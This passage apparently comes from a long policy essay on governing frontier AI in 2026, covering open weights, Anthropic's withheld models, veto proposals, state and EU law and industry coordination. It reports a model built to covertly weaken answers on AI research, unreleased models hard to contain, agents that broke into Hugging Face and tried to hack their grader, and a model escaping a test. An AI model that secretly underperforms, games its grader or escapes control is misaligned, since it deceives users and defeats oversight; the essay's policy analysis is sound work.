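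The issue reached Washington in July, after a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. OpenAI signed only days after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Amodei replied to the critics that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

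Both sides have commercial interests, so those interests offer little help in judging between them. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain safety rules that keep competitors out. Anthropic and OpenAI do stand to gain from such rules, but Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who runs them.

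### Concentration of power

Another argument against gatekeeping is that it concentrates power. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the journalist Kelsey Piper observed that a private company now held powerful zero-day exploits for almost every well-known software project. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Piper and adds that this also concentrates risk, because thieves now had much more reason to steal Anthropic's weights.

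Asawa and Gonzalez argue in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that outsiders should not take frontier developers' policy advice at face value. These developers see the dangers of their models before anyone else does, but they also profit from rules that burden competitors. Even if a developer is sincere, outsiders cannot tell whether it is warning them because of the danger or because it would profit.

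Asawa and Gonzalez want power spread more widely, but they doubt that open weights alone can achieve it. They expect few open developers to keep up, because training a frontier model is expensive and giving it away earns little. Nobody can enforce safeguards on weights after releasing them, and they think a government willing to restrict guarded models will not accept equally strong unguarded ones. Supporters of openness therefore face a dilemma, because an open model strong enough to challenge the leading companies is probably strong enough to be dangerous, while a weaker, safer one would leave power where it is.

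Kimi K3 appeared a month later and weakened the point about cost, since at least one company had found it worthwhile to publish a model near the frontier, but it did not resolve the dilemma. Asawa and Gonzalez propose public-interest institutions that could do frontier research themselves and inspect companies' models from the inside, with permanent support from government, industry and philanthropy. These institutions would spread knowledge of the most capable models without giving everyone a copy. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this to medicine, where a company develops a drug but regulators and outside researchers help decide whether it is fit for use.

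### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

A dispute in June concerned a capability that Anthropic withheld from its customers but used itself. When Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June, readers found on page 13 of its 319-page system card that it would deliberately weaken its answers to requests for help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. The limits covered work such as designing AI chips and writing the software that trains a large model across many machines.

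Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article by Lambert, preserves the original wording. Anthropic planned to alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it worked, or make small changes to its weights. The limits on cybersecurity, biology and distillation, by contrast, were visible to the user. (The Stimson Center's account says that the hidden limits applied to distillation, but the original text lists it among the visible ones.)

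Anthropic wrote in the card that it set the limits because it was concerned about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this danger was. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The reaction was fierce, and some of it came from people who usually sympathise with Anthropic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Lambert calling the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy of "secret sabotage" greatly helped those who say that AI safety is hype meant to justify monopoly. Others worried that academics could no longer test the model properly, because they would not know whether a poor answer was the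 best the model could do.

Anthropic backed down late the following evening, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and make the switch visible. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers.

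Anthropic kept the restriction. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company now also cited national security, saying that foreign adversaries might use Claude to improve their own chips. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the new openness but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said it had not fully repaired the broken trust.

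Public criticism changed the policy in about a day, faster than any regulator could have. It worked only because Anthropic had described the limits in its system card. Customers would otherwise have struggled to detect them, since a weakened answer looks much like an ordinary mistake.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic said it did not want to accelerate AI, yet let its own researchers use the model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's. The frontier would still advance, and the leader's advantage would grow. This objection applies even now that the limits are visible. Howard proposed instead that everyone except the company with the best model be allowed to use it for frontier research. That would remove the unfairness, but it would probably not stop progress for long, because a close rival could use the model to overtake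 the company that built it.

### Models that a company withholds and still uses

By August, Anthropic had disclosed in a risk report that its staff were using a model it did not sell, called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Staff used both models heavily for coding, generating data and longer autonomous tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains in normal research, so it may not have been withholding the model for safety reasons. But the company was less confident in its assessment of the model's risks than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

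In November the gap appeared to be much larger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some results were already public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones.

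In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having such models. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of a model.

If a company keeps using a model internally, withholding it from customers prevents them from misusing it but does much less about the other dangers. A thief can still steal the weights, and the model can still do harm on its own. For example, the models that broke into Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not yet released. Withholding also gives the company a private advantage, because competitors and independent researchers cannot examine the model.

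For people who fear concentrated power, this is about the worst arrangement. Yet wide access is a poor remedy for a model that its developer cannot control, since every new user would add another place where it could go wrong. If Mills's sources are right, the better response is to limit internal use as well. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research is a very small step in that direction. Some people Mills interviewed would keep the models inside the companies and sell products built on them for fields such as science and mathematics. That would give outsiders some of the benefits while leaving the companies in full control.

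### Weights, casual attackers and slow repairs

Defenders of restriction reply first that nobody can recall published weights. Amodei makes this point in a passage quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, and the Linux Foundation concedes it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of open models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Because a company that waits too long can still release its model later, the inability to recall weights is a strong reason for caution about publishing them. It is a much weaker argument against OpenAI's kind of verified access, because the developer can close an account.

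Wide access may also help attackers with little training most, since they often can't build exploits themselves, while skilled intelligence services already can. Anthropic warned in May that releasing a model like Mythos Preview without safeguards would soon make it far cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software.

Critics answer that the capability was spreading anyway. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes that within weeks two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, had achieved comparable results with older open-weight models. But Schneier on Security's *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* responds to the Aisle work by pointing out that finding a flaw is different from turning it into an attack, and Anthropic had worried most about the second. An imperfect barrier can still be useful if it stops people who would not try very hard. Artzi, in *Open models,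 narrow interests, hard questions*, compares such a barrier to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table, although he depends on open models for his own academic research.

Repairs also take time. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. These figures somewhat overstate the backlog, because many reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed patches released without public notice. Still, giving more people a tool for finding flaws would not help volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle, and it would help attackers find the same flaws before the volunteers fixed them.

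The Stimson Center could fairly respond that this is why the money should go to patching. Anthropic's figures also show that access can speed up repairs for some users. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They were faster largely because they were fixing their own code. Wide access therefore seems to help most when organisations have their own software and programmers, while volunteer projects need people and money more than a better model.

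Most of these critics accept that some restriction was reasonable in April. The Stimson Center allows that a temporary one may have been right for the first model of its kind, and the R Street Institute says Anthropic's approach seemed responsible. Schneier and Lie thought it sensible to let the largest vendors patch first. The critics disagree with Anthropic mainly about who should get access and how long the restriction should last. Anthropic made general release depend on better safeguards, while the resilience argument implies that the restriction should end once comparable models are widely available, because attackers would then no longer need the restricted one.

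## The case for a public veto, national or international

Most supporters of a public veto think Anthropic chose well in April. They object that the company could legally have put Mythos Preview on sale instead, and that no government body had the job of stopping it. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay in the American law and policy forum Just Security, distinguishes relief from protection. One company's restraint can bring relief, but the public is protected only if someone can make the next company hold back too.

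The argument depends more on the number of developers than on their character. Several were heading for the same capability, and each would decide for itself whether to release it. If five companies each had a 90% chance of holding back, and decided independently, the chance that all five held back would be about 59%. One release is enough to give attackers the tool. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in November that even if most frontier companies operate safely, a single defector can put the public at risk.

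The evidence is mixed on whether rivals will release a capability that one company withholds. *After Mythos*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI classed as High risk for cybersecurity and then released, allegedly without some of the safeguards the classification required. But OpenAI later limited its strongest security tools to vetted users and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so Anthropic's closest rival also held some capabilities back. The fear that rivals will release what others withhold looks better founded for open-weight developers. The Chinese company behind Kimi K3 published weights that came close to the best American models, and an American veto could not have bound it.

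### Four proposed designs

Just Security and ARI each proposed a form of public control in the spring. In June, Anthropic (2026) also published a legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares AI models to aircraft. In November, Amodei set out five broader principles for legislation.

| Proposal | What triggers review | Who tests | Who decides | Appeal |
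|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Security | A planned broad release of a model that crosses a defined line | A regulator | The Federal Trade Commission or a new agency | None specified |
| ARI | A planned deployment of a model with dangerous capabilities | Independent evaluators | Not specified | None specified |
| Anthropic, June | Thresholds for computing power and company size | The developer and an outside evaluator | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | Fast-track judicial review |
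| Amodei, November | The start of training or internal use, as well as release | Government agencies or organisations they license | The government | A defined administrative process |

The Just Security essay proposes letting a regulator pause a release, and it supports California's existing legal threshold for catastrophic harm, roughly 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. It compares the review to a bank stress test, in which supervisors check whether a bank could survive a crisis. Testers cannot measure future deaths or damage directly, so the regulator would need to decide which test results, such as a working exploit against power grid software, imply harm on that scale. The essay does not say how to make that decision, and most disputes would probably be about it.

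The regulator would also step in only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available. Just Security chose this limit so that companies could train and test freely. The power would therefore not have covered Project Glasswing, Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, or the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's internal tests.

ARI focuses more on who bears the burden of proof. It wants developers of the most dangerous models to write a safety case that sets out their evidence, assumptions and remaining doubts, which outside evaluators would check before deployment. Under Just Security's design, a regulator must find that a model is dangerous before it can block it, so a model with inconclusive test results goes on sale. If a safety case had to succeed first, the same model would stay off the market. Because tests are often inconclusive, the burden of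 proof may matter more than which agency holds the power. But ARI does not say who would rule on a disputed safety case.

ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause took a firmer position in a September letter to Senate leaders. They asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies.

### From aircraft certification to a licence to train

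Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model, and compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) power over aircraft. An aircraft maker must show the FAA that a new design meets its safety standards before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the agency can ground the aircraft later.

The essay explains that he had supported only transparency laws until then because regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about a complicated trade-off, and because the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He thought a law written in advance, in 2023 or 2024, would probably have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He treats Mythos Preview as evidence that one of those risks had arrived and that legislators could now write rules for it.

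Anthropic's framework shows how the power would work. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers must test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer must engage an evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator sees unredacted risk reports and the most capable models, and publishes its own review.

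A government agency could then act if it found any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency. The agency might have to sue rather than impose penalties itself, with a fast track or temporary orders for imminent dangers. It might have to act only on the listed violations, never on its own view of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike.

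This is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. The FAA approves a design before it enters service, but under the framework a developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, and the evaluator reviews risk reports that come out every six months. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model before any outsider had judged it, and the agency would act afterwards. Anthropic says policymakers could start with a light version and strengthen it later.

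If the agency can't use its own judgment of the risk, the evaluator becomes very powerful, and a developer has an incentive to hire a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign them at random in high-stakes cases. Aviation had a similar problem when the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two crashes killed 346 people before regulators around the world grounded the plane in 2019.

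The November principles go much further. Companies would have to assess each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and the government could block training and internal use as well as sale. Amodei asks for a well-defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He also wants outside evaluators working at the companies, a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successors, and a way to moderate the industry's pace.

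For that last purpose, Amodei had suggested either limiting the computing power companies use for research or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he now prefers thresholds, with a qualified agency in charge, because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model before it threatened anyone. Anthropic's June framework would make developers report on the risks of models they use internally, but only the November principles explicitly let the government block that use. Those principles also give the government the most power of the four designs, and the outline contains much less than the June framework about how a company could challenge a decision.

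### Testing without a veto

Some proposals in Washington stop short of a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute observes that the rule's strength would depend on the agency's staff and tools. An understaffed CAISI would miss deadlines, making the requirement largely ineffective.

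Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger measure in September. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

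### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level in Anthropic's framework. Anthropic endorsed the bill but warned that this threshold might miss some powerful models. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including the release of a model that the company's framework promised to withhold. But that sum is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size, and the state cannot stop the release.

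New York's RAISE Act became law in its final form in March 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that prohibition. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety evaluations and a means of shutting models down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws up to June 2026, finds that, in general, the stricter state bills failed and the ones that resembled existing industry practice passed.

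The European Union has the strongest of the three laws. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to tell the European Commission about them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The EU's AI Office now has three main powers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains article by article. It can demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code. If it then finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide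 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding in place of further action.

A developer therefore does not need permission to release a model in Europe, but the Commission can reverse the release. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes technical discussions with companies as its first choice, with formal powers in reserve. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern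 mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned this power in connection with specific incidents.

The Act may not cover the cases that now worry people most. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. This raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. Just Security also objected that the Act requires companies to reduce risk without specifying by how much. Until the Commission or a court settles that, a company facing a recall could argue that it had already done enough.

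Neither these laws nor the four proposals can compel a release. Each proposal would let the government stop a model, but none would let it make a company sell one. A hospital or bank that wanted Mythos Preview in April would have been no better off under any of them. A public veto addresses the concern that a company will release too much, but it does not help people who think a company is withholding too much unless the same public body also has a say over who gets access.

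### Countries outside the decision

That gap is largest for other countries. Ten days after the launch, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on the methods behind modern AI, raised it in an interview for *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026). He said it made no sense that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else", and asked about the companies and countries that had no access. At the time, the Bank of England was pressing Anthropic to give British banks access. Concern about the model also dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where European regulators said they could not yet tell how exposed their banks were.

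Bengio called for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to oversee such decisions. He also wanted governments, especially the American one, to make developers responsible for avoiding harm to other countries' infrastructure. His objection also applies to a national veto, because an official in Washington would have a better claim than Amodei to decide for Americans but no more right to decide for a bank in Lagos. When Anthropic extended access to organisations in more than 15 countries in June, the company still chose them itself.

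Bengio's preferred model has since become stricter. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that by September he was comparing the guardrails AI needs to nuclear arms controls, with treaties and international institutions. His earlier essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), argued that countries should manage the most powerful AI as a global public good because its dangers cross borders.

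The usual model for an international authority over AI is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 essay by OpenAI's leaders, suggested that the most powerful AI would eventually need a similar body. For systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, it would carry out inspections, require audits and restrict deployment.

The real IAEA has less power than this. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. If the inspectors find a violation, the agency's board can refer it to the United Nations Security Council, but the agency can't close a reactor. The five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises accept inspections only voluntarily. In AI, the equivalent of those five is the United States and China, which have the leading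 developers. An AI agency would have to start by persuading them to accept closer inspection than they have ever allowed of their nuclear weapons.

Inspectors would also have a harder job. They can weigh uranium, but someone can copy a model's weights in hours and hide them on ordinary disks. Training is easier to observe because it takes very large numbers of specialised chips. According to Just Security, a handful of companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, make the chips and the machinery for producing them, and governments could make access to the largest clusters depend on a risk assessment. An agency that counted chips could probably detect a large training run, but it could do much less about a finished model that someone had stolen or published.

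In return for inspections, the treaty also recognises states' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA keeps a reserve of uranium fuel in Kazakhstan for members that cannot buy it elsewhere. A similar agreement on AI might promise every member defensive access to a model like Mythos, or have its agency scan members' critical software. Without such benefits, most countries would be agreeing to let a few powerful states decide what everyone else could have.

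China makes the bargain especially difficult. Bengio thinks any meaningful response has to include it, and he estimated in April that its leading models were about six months behind America's. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, but he wants to keep advanced chips from it. Those aims are compatible when the coordination is limited, as with the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the two governments took steps towards in September. They are harder to combine in a full inspection system, because China would open its data centres to inspectors while other members used export controls to hold it back.

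Existing cooperation is much more limited. Christoph mentions a network, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, that develops shared methods for testing advanced models. The network has no authority over releases, but an agency with that authority would need agreed tests before it could enforce anything.

### Prior restraint and the limits of agencies

American courts apply a strong presumption against prior restraint, a government order that blocks speech or publication in advance. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. If releasing a model counts as speech, a law requiring approval before release would face the same presumption.

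Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI models from a public veto. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that licensing rules for exporting encryption code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbot as protected speech.

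A veto would be hardest to defend legally against open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse, because publishing a model's weights looks more like publishing code. Selling access to a tool that can break into computers looks more like providing a service, which governments routinely license.

Careful drafting would help. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who licenses films must go to court promptly, carry the burden of proof, and delay the film only briefly in the meantime. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue, with a fast track for urgent cases, comes close to these conditions. It would also reduce a difficulty created by *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Court held that the SEC could not use its own judges to impose fines for securities fraud, because defendants were entitled to a jury.

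Separate cases limit what agencies can do without Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required an agency to have clear authority from Congress before making a decision of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. So the Federal Trade Commission could not safely adopt Just Security's pause power under its existing statutes, and Congress would have to grant it explicitly.

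That would answer the objection about authority, but the rules would be hard to keep current. If Congress writes exact thresholds into the law, they may be out of date within a year or two. If it leaves them to an agency, the agency must usually publish a draft rule and respond to public comments, which often takes more than a year. A company can then sue. Anthropic wants the agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers. Congress could allow for such reviews by naming the kinds of harm in the statute and leaving the technical tests to the agency, though a court might still have to decide whether the statute was clear enough.

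### Favouritism and established companies

A government that can block a product can use that power against a company it dislikes. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a threat to its supply chain in a dispute over AI safeguards, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In June, the government used an export-control order against Anthropic's models, which added to the concern.

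Anthropic's answer is to require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and act only on listed violations, and to give companies quick access to a judge. These protections would make open favouritism difficult, but delay is harder to police. An agency that requests more documents from one company than from another may never issue a decision that a court can overturn, and in this market a company can lose its lead in a few months. A firm deadline would help, but the rules would also have to specify what happens when it passes, since automatic release favours the companies and automatic refusal favours the agency.

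Rules can also protect the companies that helped to write them. A large developer can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new one, and two of the four designs come from a market leader. Anthropic's thresholds are supposed to prevent this by exempting small firms. But a start-up that earned less than $500 million and spent less than $1 billion a year on research would be exempt even if it trained a model as dangerous as Mythos. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capability may make more sense later. That would close this gap, but it would also subject more small companies to the rules.

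But suspicion of a proposal's author is not a good reason to reject it. Karpf, who thinks Amodei already has too much power, agrees with him that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom and that regulation can change those incentives. His distrust is a reason to give the public a stronger role and leave less of the drafting to the companies.

### Slowness

Public bodies will rarely review a model in a single day, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Amodei complains in the same June essay that American and European regulators typically take seven or eight years to move a drug through their process. If AI approval took even a tenth of that time, a model could be obsolete before it went on sale, and defenders would have to wait for it along with everyone else.

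Much of a drug's delay comes from trials on patients, though, and testing an AI model doesn't require waiting to see whether it cures or harms anyone. A shortage of staff is more likely to slow the agency down. Christoph describes the EU unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that it grow to at least 160 people by 2030. An agency could also begin testing while a company was still training a model, as the November principles would allow, and finish close to the planned release date. It would then need regular access to the company's unfinished work, which is more intrusive than a review at the end.

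Even a fast agency would miss some of the ways a capability can spread. ARI acknowledges that a safety case can only constrain decisions that go through a developer. It does not stop others from learning a technique from published research or training a copy on a model's answers.

### The Congress of January 2027

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, has promised to make AI a top priority. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then, including *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Its list of critical incidents, such as stolen weights and loss of control of a model, closely resembles Anthropic's. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee and so its likely next chair, set out six principles for addressing catastrophic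 risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

President Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the administration to veto anything Congress enacted. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate on safety.

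A compromise would probably depend on preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a House proposal for preemption, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft of September would have created a federal blocking power and overridden state laws. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says he wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states may exceed, and the coalition behind ARI's letter asked for the same.

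Supporters of a veto may therefore have to choose between a federal power to block releases and the freedom of states to go further. No state can currently block a frontier model, so supporters who chose the federal power would give up little protection in the short term. They would lose more if a later administration declined to use that power, because the states could not then step in.

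## The case for companies acting together under outside inspection

AI companies could agree to slow down long before Congress passes a law. A company that holds back alone may lose customers and staff, and a less careful rival may release the same capability a few months later. Supporters of joint action therefore want the leading developers to hold back together, with outside inspectors placed in each company to confirm that they do. Most of their proposals concern how fast companies build more capable models, but the same arrangements could support a joint decision to delay a release.

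### Why no company slows down alone

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) treats the race between developers as a collective action problem, a term he takes from an earlier paper by Amanda Askell and others. All the companies would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it gains by defecting.

The remedy depends on what the companies want. Only a penalty could hold back a company that would race ahead even if it knew its rivals had stopped. A company that would prefer to slow down, and races only because it fears that others won't, mainly needs proof that they have slowed down. Anthropic claims to be the second kind. Felstead quotes an essay from its research institute saying that the company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Inspection might be enough for a group of such companies,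 but outsiders can't tell how many there are.

Appeals to conscience have not worked. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense then anyway, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from studying them.

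In July 2026, employees of the AI companies warned in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement's site lists 1,171 signatories, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200.

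The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Each company's leaders could see that senior people at rival companies shared their worry. Schulman also wanted the companies themselves to start designing mechanisms for coordinating before the government got involved.

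### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his own plan on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Second, he was alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's models had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of models could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

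His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing access, roughly equal to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledges that some useful agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
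- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators. Amodei describes them as the key to verifying any later promise, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it would slow down if others demonstrably did. An inspector working inside a company could probably tell whether it had stopped training its next model, while one who only tested products on sale could not.

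Amodei thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, though he does not want to halt training.

### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis said

Several of Amodei's competitors publicly agreed with him within days. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI builds the Grok models, both said AI development needed to slow down. It also lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

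Altman's position had some precedent at OpenAI. In June, the company's *a blueprint for a federal framework* had proposed that democratic processes, not any one lab or company, should decide the pace of AI. In September OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing, which Altman said would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That may ease shareholder pressure to release models quickly. But postponing the listing does not itself delay any model, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

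There is less evidence on Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, commented on the employees' statement and named him as one of the leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down. That is a weaker position than supporting a slowdown now. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House accord for the company later that month.

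Agreeing that the industry should slow down commits a company to little unless it also accepts a date, a limit or an inspector. Two months later, in his November essay, Amodei still treated a limit on the industry's pace as a matter for future legislation, but inspection had progressed faster, at least at his own company.

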